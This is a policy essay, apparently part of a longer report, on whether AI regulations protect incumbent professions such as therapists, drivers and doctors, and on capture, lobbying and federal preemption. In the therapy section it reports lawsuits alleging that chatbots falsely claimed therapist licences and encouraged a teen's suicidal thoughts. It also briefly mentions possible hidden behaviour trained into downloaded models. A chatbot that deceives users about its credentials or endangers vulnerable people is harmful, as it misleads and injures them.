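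Opferman told the committee that insurers saw AI as "a cheaper therapy option". This may be the therapists' most serious commercial worry. An app that patients choose for themselves takes little income from therapists today, because so many patients can't find a therapist, but an insurer that paid only for the app could take a great deal. Texas ranchers feared something similar from meat packers. Patients might also suffer if their insurer stopped paying for a human therapist, so they share the profession's interest on this point. But a state could address this by requiring insurers to keep covering human therapists, without banning the app.

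Hillman also said at the hearing that "we are also protecting licensed professionals", who "go through a lot of intense work". This was partly an argument about fraud, because Hillman went on to complain about people advertising an algorithm as a clinical therapist. It is hard to tell a sincere worry about impostors from an interest in having fewer competitors here, because both lead to the same rule.

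In Maine, an opinion piece in the Sun Journal said the sponsor had drafted the bill with Spurwink, a provider of mental health services, and others. In California, the health industry was divided over a similar bill, SB 903. Associations of psychologists and family therapists sponsored it together with a healthcare union. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 903* (2026) lists the state's hospital and medical associations among its opponents. Hospitals can use AI to treat more patients with the same staff, whereas therapists in private practice earn their living mainly by talking with patients. The bill passed by 40 votes to 0 and 74 to 1, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026), but Governor Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026.

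The Illinois medical society, by contrast, supported that state's law. The law excludes physicians from its definition of a licensed professional, so its limits on how professionals use AI appear not to apply to them. Unless other rules impose similar limits on doctors, this exemption is hard to justify by the risk of harm, since a chatbot supplied by a psychiatrist is no safer for a patient than one supplied by a psychologist.

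### Chatbot harms and therapy trials

The most alarming evidence comes from chatbots not built for therapy. The mother of Sewell Setzer III, the 14-year-old whose death the social workers cited, sued Character.ai, a service for talking to invented characters. According to the California committee, the lawsuit alleged that a chatbot falsely told Setzer it had been a licensed therapist since 1999. The two sides agreed to settle in January 2026. Another lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT validated 16-year-old Adam Raine's suicidal thoughts over several months, discouraged him from seeking his family's help and advised him on methods. If these allegations are true, a ban on posing as a therapist might have helped Setzer, but Nevada's ban on purpose-built therapy AI would not have helped Raine.

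Chatbots built for therapy can fail too. *Testimony of Representative Amy D. Kuhn introducing LD 2082* (Kuhn, 2026) describes a test in which researchers told a therapy chatbot that they had just lost their job and asked which New York bridges were taller than 25 metres. The chatbot listed the heights of nearby bridges.

Trials have also found benefits. In 2017, researchers gave 70 college students either information or two weeks with Woebot, a chatbot that chose from pre-written replies, and the Woebot users ended up less depressed. In a 2025 trial, people who used Therabot, which generates its own replies, improved more over four weeks than people on a waiting list, although staff monitored the conversations. According to the California committee, early studies of such chatbots found small to moderate improvements, about half as large as those from conventional therapy, mostly in people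 with mild or moderate problems. In another study the committee cites, people were three times more likely to complete their therapy sessions if they used Wysa, an AI tool that supports patients between appointments with a human therapist.

These results don't settle whether the products are safe. If a chatbot gave a dangerous answer to one user in 10,000, a trial with 100 users would miss the problem about 99% of the time. Woebot had roughly 1.5 million users before it closed in 2025, so the same rate would have meant about 150 dangerous answers. Trials need to be much larger, or companies need to report failures after release, before anyone can be confident about rare harms.

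A ban also harms people, though they are harder to identify. Nearly half of American adults with mental health needs report obstacles to getting care, such as cost or a lack of therapists. Kuhn acknowledged that some people turn to apps because their therapist isn't available in the middle of the night, but thought they would do better to call 988, the national crisis line. That is good advice in a crisis, but less helpful for someone with mild anxiety who can't afford weekly appointments. The Reason Foundation's *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* argues that the state could be denying residents a safe and effective treatment. The trials don't establish that it is safe, but losing access to it could still harm residents.

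The evidence supports much of these laws. Nobody benefits when software claims to hold a licence, and asking for consent to AI recording takes little effort. Therapists should also have to check AI-written notes, since Hillman described a case in which software turned a remark about a client's father into an account of abuse. But the Illinois and Nevada bans on supervised chatbot conversations seem to protect demand for therapists more than they protect patients. They forbid the kind of use that Wysa's results support, and they stop professionals from using a chatbot with patients even if regulators have found it effective.

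Nevada's committee chair, Angela Taylor, worried that because the legislature meets every two years, people would have to wait if "something amazing" appeared within six months. A lobbyist for school boards suggested exempting tools that a federal agency had found safe. The final act contains no such exemption, although it requires the education department to find a way to examine how accurate and effective AI is when school counsellors use it. The vetoed California bill would have exempted tools that the Food and Drug Administration had cleared, so it fitted the evidence better than either law that passed.

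The Illinois and Nevada laws on AI therapy are probably the closest AI equivalent to the Texas ban on cultivated meat. The profession helped write them, officials mentioned its jobs, and parts of them are stricter than the evidence justifies. But Texas had almost no evidence that cultivated meat had hurt anyone, while legislators in Illinois and Nevada were responding to reports of deaths. Many of those legislators would probably have wanted some restriction even if social workers had not been involved.

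### Human drivers in trucks and robotaxis

The Teamsters, a union that represents many truck drivers, have campaigned for laws that require a person in the cab. California's AB 316 (2023) would have required a trained human operator in autonomous vehicles weighing more than 10,000 pounds. The legislature passed it with large majorities, but Governor Newsom vetoed it, saying the state's motor vehicle department already had the authority it needed. He vetoed a similar bill, AB 2286, in 2024.

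For a company selling driverless freight, a rule requiring a human operator has much the same effect as a ban, because most of the saving comes from not paying a driver. The operator has to be there for the whole journey, whereas mandatory review of an AI's decisions can take a few minutes of a professional's time.

The safety evidence is much better for robotaxis than for trucks, which began regular driverless commercial trips in Texas only in 2025. Researchers at Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, compared its crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with estimates for human drivers on similar roads. They found 85% fewer crashes that caused suspected serious injuries. Waymo has an interest in that result, but it has to report crashes to federal regulators, so outsiders can check much of the data. The figures come from a few mostly warm cities, so they are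 weak evidence for how safely a loaded truck would drive on a motorway or a car in a Boston snowstorm.

In 2023, it was reasonable to want a human in self-driving heavy trucks while companies gathered evidence. AB 316 would have required one for at least five years, regardless of the trucks' safety record. A rule that ended once the trucks had driven a set distance with fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have protected the public just as well, but given the Teamsters less.

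In 2025, Boston city councillors, with the Teamsters' support, proposed a similar requirement for robotaxis and a study of their effects on the city. Snow and narrow streets justify local testing with a human on board, but not a permanent operator if the tests go well. In New York, state law already kept driverless services out. Governor Hochul proposed in January 2026 to allow limited services outside New York City, but withdrew the plan in February for lack of support in the legislature. Unions representing transport workers and taxi drivers had opposed it. Incumbents have an easier task when a restrictive law already exists, because they only have to prevent its repeal. Car dealers had the same advantage when Tesla arrived.

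Regulators do need power over these companies. In 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco after another car had hit her. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused it of withholding information about the crash. The incident is a stronger argument for permits and mandatory crash reports than for requiring a human operator in every vehicle.

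### Doctors and managers who must make the final decision

Other laws let organisations use AI but require a person to make the decision. California's SB 1120 (2024), which the California Medical Association sponsored, bars health insurers from letting AI alone deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A doctor or another qualified health professional must decide, considering the patient's own circumstances.

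Doctors have a financial stake in the law because they earn more when insurers approve treatment, though patients who need the treatment gain too. Reviewing denials also creates some work for doctors, but it is a small part of the profession's income. The law doesn't stop AI from approving care. The same association opposed California's therapy bill, which would have restricted how its own members' workplaces used AI. It seems to object more to insurers' control over AI in medicine than to the use of AI itself.

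The law's weakness is that human review can be a formality. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, a large insurer, had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. SB 1120's requirement to consider individual circumstances is therefore more useful to patients than its requirement that a doctor decide, if the state enforces it.

Unions won a comparable rule for workplaces in 2026. California's SB 947, sponsored by the California Federation of Labor Unions, bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire workers. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that the California Chamber of Commerce led the opposition, arguing that the bill's definitions were too broad. Newsom signed the bill the same day he vetoed the therapy bill.

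SB 947 protects workers from automated decisions about them, not from AI products that compete with them. It may preserve a few jobs for managers, but managers didn't sponsor it. An employer can still replace a whole department with AI, as long as a human takes part in the decision to dismiss people. The bill therefore does little to preserve jobs, though it is a fairly good way to catch errors in an automated assessment.

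### Lawyers and performers

Lawyers rarely need a new AI law, because states already restrict legal practice to people with a licence. In 2023 DoNotPay planned to have AI tell a defendant through an earpiece what to say in traffic court. Its founder dropped the plan, saying state bar officials had threatened prosecution. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered DoNotPay to pay $193,000 for advertising a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer.

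The commission's response was much better targeted than a licensing rule. It penalised a claim the company couldn't support, and left the company free to sell a product that works. A licensing rule can exclude even accurate advice if no lawyer gives it. The rule has some basis, because bad legal advice can lead to someone losing their home, but many people who might use a legal chatbot don't have a lawyer. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans got no help or too little for 92% of their serious civil legal problems. For them, a ban on unlicensed AI mainly removes the cheapest option. States could instead require testing and insurance, and limit the ban to cases where mistakes are hardest to undo.

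Performers have asked for a narrower law. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, sponsored California's AB 2602 (2024) on digital replicas, which are computer-generated copies of a real person's voice or appearance. Under AB 2602, a contract can't let a studio use a replica for work the performer would otherwise have done in person if the contract doesn't describe the intended uses in reasonably specific terms and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union to negotiate it.

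AB 2602 clearly protects actors' income, but it does so by giving them control over their own likeness. A studio can still use a replica on agreed terms or invent a character that resembles nobody. Unauthorised copies of a voice can also harm anyone, not just actors. The law fits its purpose unusually well for one sponsored by an occupation, and better than a rule requiring studios to cast a human in every role would.

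### Data centres

Residents, rather than a threatened trade, have led most campaigns against data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI models. In August 2025 the city of St. Charles, Missouri, imposed a one-year moratorium on new data centres after residents objected to a large project near the wells that supply some of their drinking water. Elsewhere, people complain about higher electricity bills and constant noise from cooling equipment. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks local opposition, counted $64 billion of projects that opponents had helped block or delay between May 2024 and March 2025.

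These moratoria on data centres don't look incumbent-driven. The residents don't sell anything that competes with AI, and they can still use chatbots that run on computers in another county. Their objections would apply equally to a data centre that stored photos. Homeowners do have money at stake, but they are trying to protect the value of their houses rather than keep customers from a rival.

Whether a town's pause on data centres resembles an incumbent-driven ban depends on how the town uses it. A year's pause is reasonable if officials use it to measure the water supply and write noise limits. If they keep renewing it, they block quiet, water-efficient buildings along with the bad ones, when a state could make developers pay for the extra power lines and a town could cap their water use. Construction unions often oppose these pauses because they want the work of building the data centres.

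## Whether AI companies gain from AI rules

Therapists and truck drivers have asked for rules that limit what AI may do. Some critics say the leading AI companies want rules too, and promote fears about safety to win regulations that burden smaller rivals more than themselves. If so, the rules would be regulatory capture by newcomers rather than protection for incumbents such as therapists and drivers.

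### The accusation and Anthropic's reply

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's theory to AI in the essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). In the essay, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would profit if regulation created a cartel of government-approved AI companies, protected from competition by start-ups and open-source software.

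In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups. Some members of Congress share his suspicion, according to *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026).

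Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that start-ups were among the company's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. He also pointed out that California's SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and said Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption.

The exemption is a much better answer than the point about customers, which is fairly weak. Anthropic could value start-ups that build apps on its models as customers while wanting to hinder those that compete with it by training their own frontier models.

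The accusers have interests too. Andreessen's firm invests in start-ups, which would gain from lighter rules. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues question the sincerity of companies and investors whose accusations of capture serve their own interests, and cite Andreessen as an example. An accusation can be self-serving and still be correct, so we need to check whether the rules would help large developers.

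### Raising rivals' costs

Salop and Scheffman described in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) how a company can gain from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its competitors' costs by more. The competitors then have to charge more or sell less, and some of their customers switch. The company can profit immediately, even if all its competitors stay in business, whereas a company that sells below cost to ruin a competitor has to accept losses first.

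Suppose a safety law costs every developer $5 million a year. That is 0.05% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year, 1% for one that takes in $500 million and 10% for one that takes in $50 million. If the largest company makes 20 cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales, it can recover its $5 million by winning $25 million in sales from the others, which is only 0.25% of its revenue. An equal cost is plausible because a small company may need nearly as much work as a large one to write a safety plan and have an auditor check it.

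If the law exempts companies with revenue below $500 million, the $50 million company pays nothing and has no reason to raise its prices. The $10 billion company still pays its $5 million but wins no customers from the small one.

The heaviest relative burden now falls on companies just above the threshold. A company that grows from $499 million to $501 million in revenue takes on a $5 million cost. With the same 20% margin, its revenue would have to reach $524 million before its profit recovered. A very large developer might benefit from this obstacle to mid-sized rivals, but that advantage is much narrower than the one Sacks described.

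The three state laws on frontier models have a similar exemption, and they apply only above a computing threshold that most start-ups don't reach. A company that can train a model at that scale also has much larger expenses than compliance. One expert told Wei and colleagues that concerns about regulation keeping out new competitors are irrelevant when a single training run costs a billion dollars.

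The accusation would be more plausible if states required a licence for every developer, especially if approval took months or required evidence that only a large company could afford to produce. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested licensing the most powerful models when he testified to the US Senate in May 2023. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) and similar critiques are also right to warn of a more general danger, that lawmakers who know little about AI turn for advice to dominant technology companies, which have a stake in the outcome.

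Even a law with an exemption could help Anthropic against rivals of its own size. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law, which costs them little and forces competitors to match them. Anthropic had said that SB 53 would formalise what it already did, so a rich competitor without a safety plan would have to spend more than Anthropic to comply. But if such plans reduce the risk of a catastrophe, the public would benefit too, so this commercial motive wouldn't make the law a bad one.

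### What experts told researchers

Wei and colleagues carried out 17 interviews in January and February 2024. They spoke to a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. They showed each expert a table of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

Experts most often named agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems and solutions policymakers consider. It came up in 15 interviews. For example, companies told officials that regulation would make America lose an "AI arms race" with China. Experts named direct advocacy in 13 interviews, influence over academic research in 10 and the selective release of information in nine. They named the social or technical prestige of industry figures and influence over the media in seven interviews each.

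Most of the experts feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted this was happening. One of the doubters reasoned that developers had little to protect because they hadn't yet turned their products into successful businesses. That reason is much weaker now that the leading developers have large revenues.

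These numbers measure how often experts mentioned a form of influence, not how much it changed policy. The sample was small and not random, and the table may have prompted some answers. The researchers also excluded anyone then affiliated with a developer of general-purpose AI, which made the sample more independent but left out people with direct knowledge of the companies' plans. Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy, though many worried about the industry's influence.

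Birhane, Angius and colleagues are more alarmed. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, they identified 249 instances of capture mechanisms. They found that the three arguments companies and governments most often used to justify them were all arguments for fewer rules: that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest is at stake.

### Lobbying records and public comments

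The watchdog Public Citizen counted 3,570 federal lobbyists who worked on AI issues in 2025 (*Generative Influence*), or 26% of all federal lobbyists (Sludge, 2026). The count includes anyone who reported lobbying on data centres or self-driving vehicles, even once. Software and services companies accounted for only 30% of these lobbyists (Public Citizen, *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI*). Many of the others worked for industries such as health care, media and finance, which may want protection from AI, permission to use it or both.

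Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Microsoft, Meta and Google spent the most. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.6 million on lobbying of all kinds and OpenAI spent $1 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). The company that critics most often accuse of regulatory capture therefore still spends fairly little. But lobbyists have to disclose only the subjects they work on, not which side they take, so we can't tell from these totals how much was spent on adding rules and how much on removing them.

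Companies can also try to influence regulators by overwhelming them with technical information. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in 2,664 public comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. Among comments of the same length, those from businesses contained less evidence than others, while those from universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. So public comments alone don't seem to give companies control over what regulators know. But the study can't rule out influence through private meetings, and it didn't cover state legislatures.

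### Money in the 2026 elections

Election spending is better evidence of what AI companies and their investors want, because each side has stated its aims. Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. It supports light regulation and a single national set of rules.

NOTUS reports that Leading the Future raised $50.3 million in 2025, including $12.5 million each from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. Andreessen and Ben Horowitz also gave $12.5 million each, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). Four people provided almost all the money, which is consistent with Olson's argument that small groups organise more easily. Leading the Future's *FEC Form 3X* (2026) shows that it raised another $25 million in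 the first three months of 2026. According to Curi's *AI safety money floods into political races* (2026), Brockman later dropped a planned second donation of $25 million, partly because of a revolt inside OpenAI.

The main rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Amodei gave it $1 million, and Earle reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes the recipient of Anthropic's money as a nonprofit and says the company barred it from spending the money on elections. That condition may have limited effect, since the group could use Anthropic's money for its other work and spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns. Curi puts election spending by AI safety groups and individual donors at $48 million, which may include some of Public First's spending.

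The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act who ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in New York City. Sledge's analysis of federal records found that they spent $21.3 million for or against Bores, out of $50.7 million in all the primaries. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, gives a slightly higher total: more than $8.1 million from Leading the Future against Bores and about $15 million from Public First in support. Bores lost in June even though Public First spent more. The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not get a nominee who opposed regulation.

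Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Donors who back likely winners will usually win whether or not their money helps, though they may still earn some goodwill. The network spent $4.8 million in its largest competitive race, supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline", defeated her.

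Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had records that favoured faster AI adoption. This would be stronger evidence if we knew how many of the Republicans who kept their seats had similar records. Democrats won by a very wide margin nationally, and Hashim's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) concludes that AI didn't decide most people's votes. Hiscott and Hendrycks's *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (2026) also describes AI's effect on the congressional results as unclear. Their caution is more convincing because they write for an AI safety organisation, which would have reason to claim a victory.

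Official filings don't always show who paid whom. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises Sledge's finding that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

### Adding rules and removing them

An industry can capture policy by adding rules that keep competitors out or by removing rules that would protect the public. Public debate about AI has focused on the first, but there is more evidence of attempts at the second. Trade associations opposed the state safety bills, legislators weakened those bills, and Leading the Future's donors paid to elect people who would override state laws.

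These attempts don't prove capture either. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, someone who accuses Leading the Future of capture would have to show that the rules it wants to remove serve the public and that its efforts plausibly helped remove them. To accuse Anthropic, they would have to show that the rules it supports harm the public and that the company intended that harm. Anthropic's support for exempting small developers makes that accusation hard to sustain for the state safety laws, but it could become easier if the company later supported removing the exemption.

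### Restrictions on Chinese models

Large American developers have a clearer interest in restrictions on Chinese AI. Several Chinese companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. American businesses use them because they are cheap and easy to adapt. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that one of these companies, DeepSeek, was "state-controlled", and urged restrictions on Chinese models that it considered a security risk.

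To respond to the security risk, Congress could ban Chinese models completely or bar them only from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. It could also pay for the development of American open models.

Suppose a start-up pays $1 million a year to run a Chinese model and would have to pay $5 million for an equally good American one. A complete ban on Chinese models would cost the start-up $4 million a year and bring an American developer $5 million in sales. The small companies that Sacks and Andreessen wanted to protect from safety laws could lose far more from the ban than from SB 53.

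The security case for restricting Chinese models depends on how people use them. Someone who types secrets into an app run from China may be sending them to a company that has to obey the Chinese government. A business that runs a downloaded model on its own American servers doesn't have to send any data to China, but it still faces other risks, such as hidden behaviour that the developer trained into the model and that current tests can't reliably rule out. That risk justifies keeping the models out of power grids and defence systems, but it is a much weaker reason to stop a travel company from using one to sort customer emails.

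By Sykes's standard, a restriction on Chinese models only in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure would be easier to defend than a complete ban, but how well it met that standard would depend on the drafting. A rule about federal contract work could cover only the software a contractor uses for the government, or all the software the contractor uses. The broader version would exclude Chinese models from much of American business while adding little security.

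Subsidizing American open models would reduce dependence on China without taking a cheap product away from anyone. Stigler's theory predicts that developers who sell access to closed models will prefer restrictions to subsidies, which would create more competitors for them. Limits on exporting advanced chips to China also raise costs for Chinese developers but not for American ones. Anthropic publicly supports strict limits, and Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists export controls among the main subjects of its lobbying. The company may sincerely believe that the limits make the world safer, but it would gain from them commercially whether or not they do.

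## Federal attempts to override state AI laws

Many AI developers and investors want one set of federal rules instead of a different set in each state, and since 2025 their allies in Washington have tried several ways to get it. Twice that year, Congress considered overriding state AI laws and then dropped the idea. President Trump then issued an executive order, which can't override a state law by itself. By December 2026, Congress had still not passed a statute overriding state AI laws.

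### Two attempts to use other bills

In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a budget bill. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the moratorium would have broadly stopped states from enforcing laws that restricted or regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, but exempted laws that made AI easier to deploy. It contained no federal rules to replace the state ones.

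The Senate can pass a budget bill with a simple majority, while most other bills need 60 of its 100 members to end debate. But every provision in a budget bill has to affect federal spending or revenue. Senate Republicans therefore rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money, so a state could in theory refuse the money and keep its AI laws.

Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, objected to the moratorium partly because her state had a law against AI copies of musicians' voices. She and Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter in the Senate, agreed on a five-year version that exempted such laws and child safety laws. Blackburn soon decided the exemptions were too weak and withdrew her support. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the whole provision.

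That margin overstates the opposition to preemption. Once the compromise had collapsed, the moratorium's supporters had little to gain by voting to keep it, and even Cruz voted to remove it. Still, Republicans held 53 seats and apparently couldn't find a majority for the milder version. Many of them must therefore have disliked it too.

The second attempt began in November, when House Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025), a report for a liberal think tank that opposed preemption. Trump endorsed the idea on social media the next day. Congress passes a defence bill every year, so members who dislike one provision are under pressure to accept it with the rest. A letter from the Office of Rep. Matsui (2025) urged the leaders of both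 parties to keep a moratorium out of the bill, and they left it out in December.

Both times, supporters of preemption tried to pass it as part of a bill that members wanted for other reasons. Michigan's car dealers had done the same with a bill about titling fees, but few legislators noticed their change until it was law. State officials noticed the AI moratorium early and had weeks to lobby against it.

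### What the executive order can and can't do

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed *Executive Order 14365* (White House, 2025). The order gave the attorney general 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws (National Law Review, *Trump Signs Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws*, 2025). It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some funding from BEAD, a programme Congress created in 2021 to bring broadband to places without it. The restriction applied to the money left after a state had paid for those connections.

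Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes two more steps the administration took that year. On 20 March the White House published a framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement that federal law implicitly preempts state laws like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict.

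None of these documents can void a state law. The Supremacy Clause gives priority to the Constitution, treaties and federal laws, whereas an executive order is an instruction from the president to federal officials. The March framework only recommends legislation. An agency can sometimes override state law by issuing a regulation, but only if Congress gave it that power. In a policy statement, an agency only explains how it reads existing law.

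The Supreme Court rejected a similar claim in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). In the introduction to a labelling regulation, the Food and Drug Administration had declared that federal approval of a drug's label overrode state lawsuits about inadequate warnings. The Court gave that declaration no weight, and a patient who had lost an arm kept her damages. Courts would probably give the FTC's statement no more weight, because they have become less willing to defer to agencies since then.

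The broadband condition is a more practical threat, because a state could lose money even if its law is valid. But conditions on federal grants normally have to come from Congress and be clear to states when they accept the money. The 2021 broadband law has no provision on AI regulation, so a state that lost funds would have a good case, though it might prefer to change its law rather than wait years for the money.

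The administration's best argument is that its order doesn't need to override state laws, because the Constitution and existing statutes already limit what states may do and the task force only asks courts to enforce those limits. In the order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump argued that differing state laws are hard for start-ups to follow, that some make developers build ideological bias into their models, and that some regulate conduct in other states.

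The complaint about other states has some merit. A developer usually trains one model for the whole country, so a rule in California can change what people in Ohio get, even though they had no vote on it. But the pork producers made much the same argument against Proposition 12, and all nine justices rejected the rule they proposed.

The FTC's theory rests on the complaint about bias. Federal law forbids companies to deceive consumers. Suppose a company sells banks a model that predicts which borrowers will default, and a state makes it adjust the predictions until two groups of borrowers get the same average score. If the company then advertises the scores as its most accurate estimates, it may be deceiving the banks. The state law could then conflict with federal law, but the company could usually avoid the problem by disclosing the adjustment. The Colorado law that Trump used as his example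 required reasonable care to prevent discrimination and did not require equal scores.

### Colorado rewrites its law

Colorado's AI Act, passed in 2024, covered AI that plays a substantial part in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, health care and similar matters. It would have required developers of these systems and the businesses that used them to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The businesses would also have had to assess their systems' effects and tell people when AI contributed to a decision about them.

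Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026, before the law took effect. It argued mainly that Colorado was violating the First Amendment by making developers change what their models produce to suit the state's view of discrimination. It also called the law too vague and objected to its effects outside Colorado. The Justice Department joined the case later that month, arguing that the law denied people equal protection because it penalised unintended differences between groups but exempted efforts to increase diversity.

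Neither argument relied on the executive order, and if the law violated the First Amendment, xAI could have won under any president. The speech argument was probably stronger for a chatbot, which answers people in words, than for software that ranks job applicants. Employers have long had to avoid discrimination in hiring, whatever tool they use.

No court decided which side was right. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law that relies mostly on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group that opposes preemption, complained that the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

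Colorado's politicians had been trying to weaken the law for some time before the lawsuit. Polis, a Democrat, had signed the original with reservations and asked legislators to improve it. In August 2025, four months before Trump's order, legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026. The new date gave them a reason to act in the spring even without the lawsuit. The lawsuit probably helped people who already wanted a milder law, and may have persuaded some of their opponents to accept one.

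States whose leaders wanted to regulate AI reacted differently. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later in the month that Trump issued his order, and Illinois adopted an audit requirement seven months after the order. Neither state waited, which suggests that the threat of a lawsuit is not enough to stop a determined state.

The rewrite also meant that neither side got a ruling it could use elsewhere. This may suit the administration, because it can threaten other states with the same untested arguments. A state with a small legal budget might give in to a weak claim, and its residents would lose whatever protection the law offered.

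### From a three-year override to the FRONTIER Act

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development of" AI models for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the draft defined development broadly, as anything a developer does or directs before deployment.

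The draft offered much more in return for overriding state laws than the 2025 moratorium did. Its *Section-by-Section Summary*, from Trahan's office, lists published safety plans, incident reports, audits by federally licensed organisations and whistleblower protections. Much of this came from the California, New York and Illinois laws that the draft would have displaced.

The line between development and use would have been hard to draw. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that many state laws don't separate the two neatly. For example, a state could have required a chatbot company to show suicidal users a crisis line number. If retraining the model was the only reliable way to do that, the company could have argued that the state was regulating development.

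Obernolte and Trahan introduced a second bill with a narrower override, H.R. 9925, on 23 July. Section 9(b) of the bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas: disclosure of how they manage catastrophic risk, outside audits of that work, and incident reporting. A *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the statutes the section targets.

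Several savings clauses, which list what a federal law leaves alone, would let states keep laws that don't target AI developers, rules for businesses and people who use AI, protections for children and rules on state purchases of AI. The override in section 9 would therefore cover less than the one in the June draft. Unlike that one, though, it has no expiry date and would last until Congress repealed it.

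The table shows how each proposal would probably affect five kinds of state law. No court has interpreted any of the texts, so some of these readings could be wrong.

| State law | 2025 moratorium | June 2026 draft | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plans, audits and incident reports for frontier models | Blocks | Blocks most duties | Blocks |
| Colorado's original AI Act | Blocks | May block developers' duties before release | Leaves |
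| Bans on AI therapy | Blocks | Leaves | Leaves |
| Human review of insurers' AI decisions | Blocks | Leaves | Leaves |
| A human operator in driverless vehicles | Probably blocks | Leaves | Leaves |

Both 2026 proposals would therefore remove the laws that look least like incumbent-driven bans and leave the rules that therapists and drivers have asked for, so they would do little about protectionism in AI law. The 2025 moratorium would have removed protectionist rules along with useful ones.

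### What section 9 leaves unclear

The word "new" in section 9(b) could cause a dispute because it might cover any duty that goes beyond the federal ones, or only duties that a state adopts after the bill passes. Under the second interpretation, California could keep enforcing SB 53. The summary from Trahan's office supports the first interpretation, but judges give more weight to a statute's text than to what its sponsors wrote about it.

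Incident reporting is another problem. The section's heading refers to frontier AI, but the text covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", and its definition of a developer includes anyone who builds or owns a model of any size. If a state required companies that make therapy chatbots to report dangerous answers, a company could argue that section 9 forbids the requirement for adult users, even though the federal reporting duties wouldn't apply to a small model. A judge might reject that argument because of the heading and the savings clause on the use of AI, but Congress could prevent the problem by adding "frontier" to the text.

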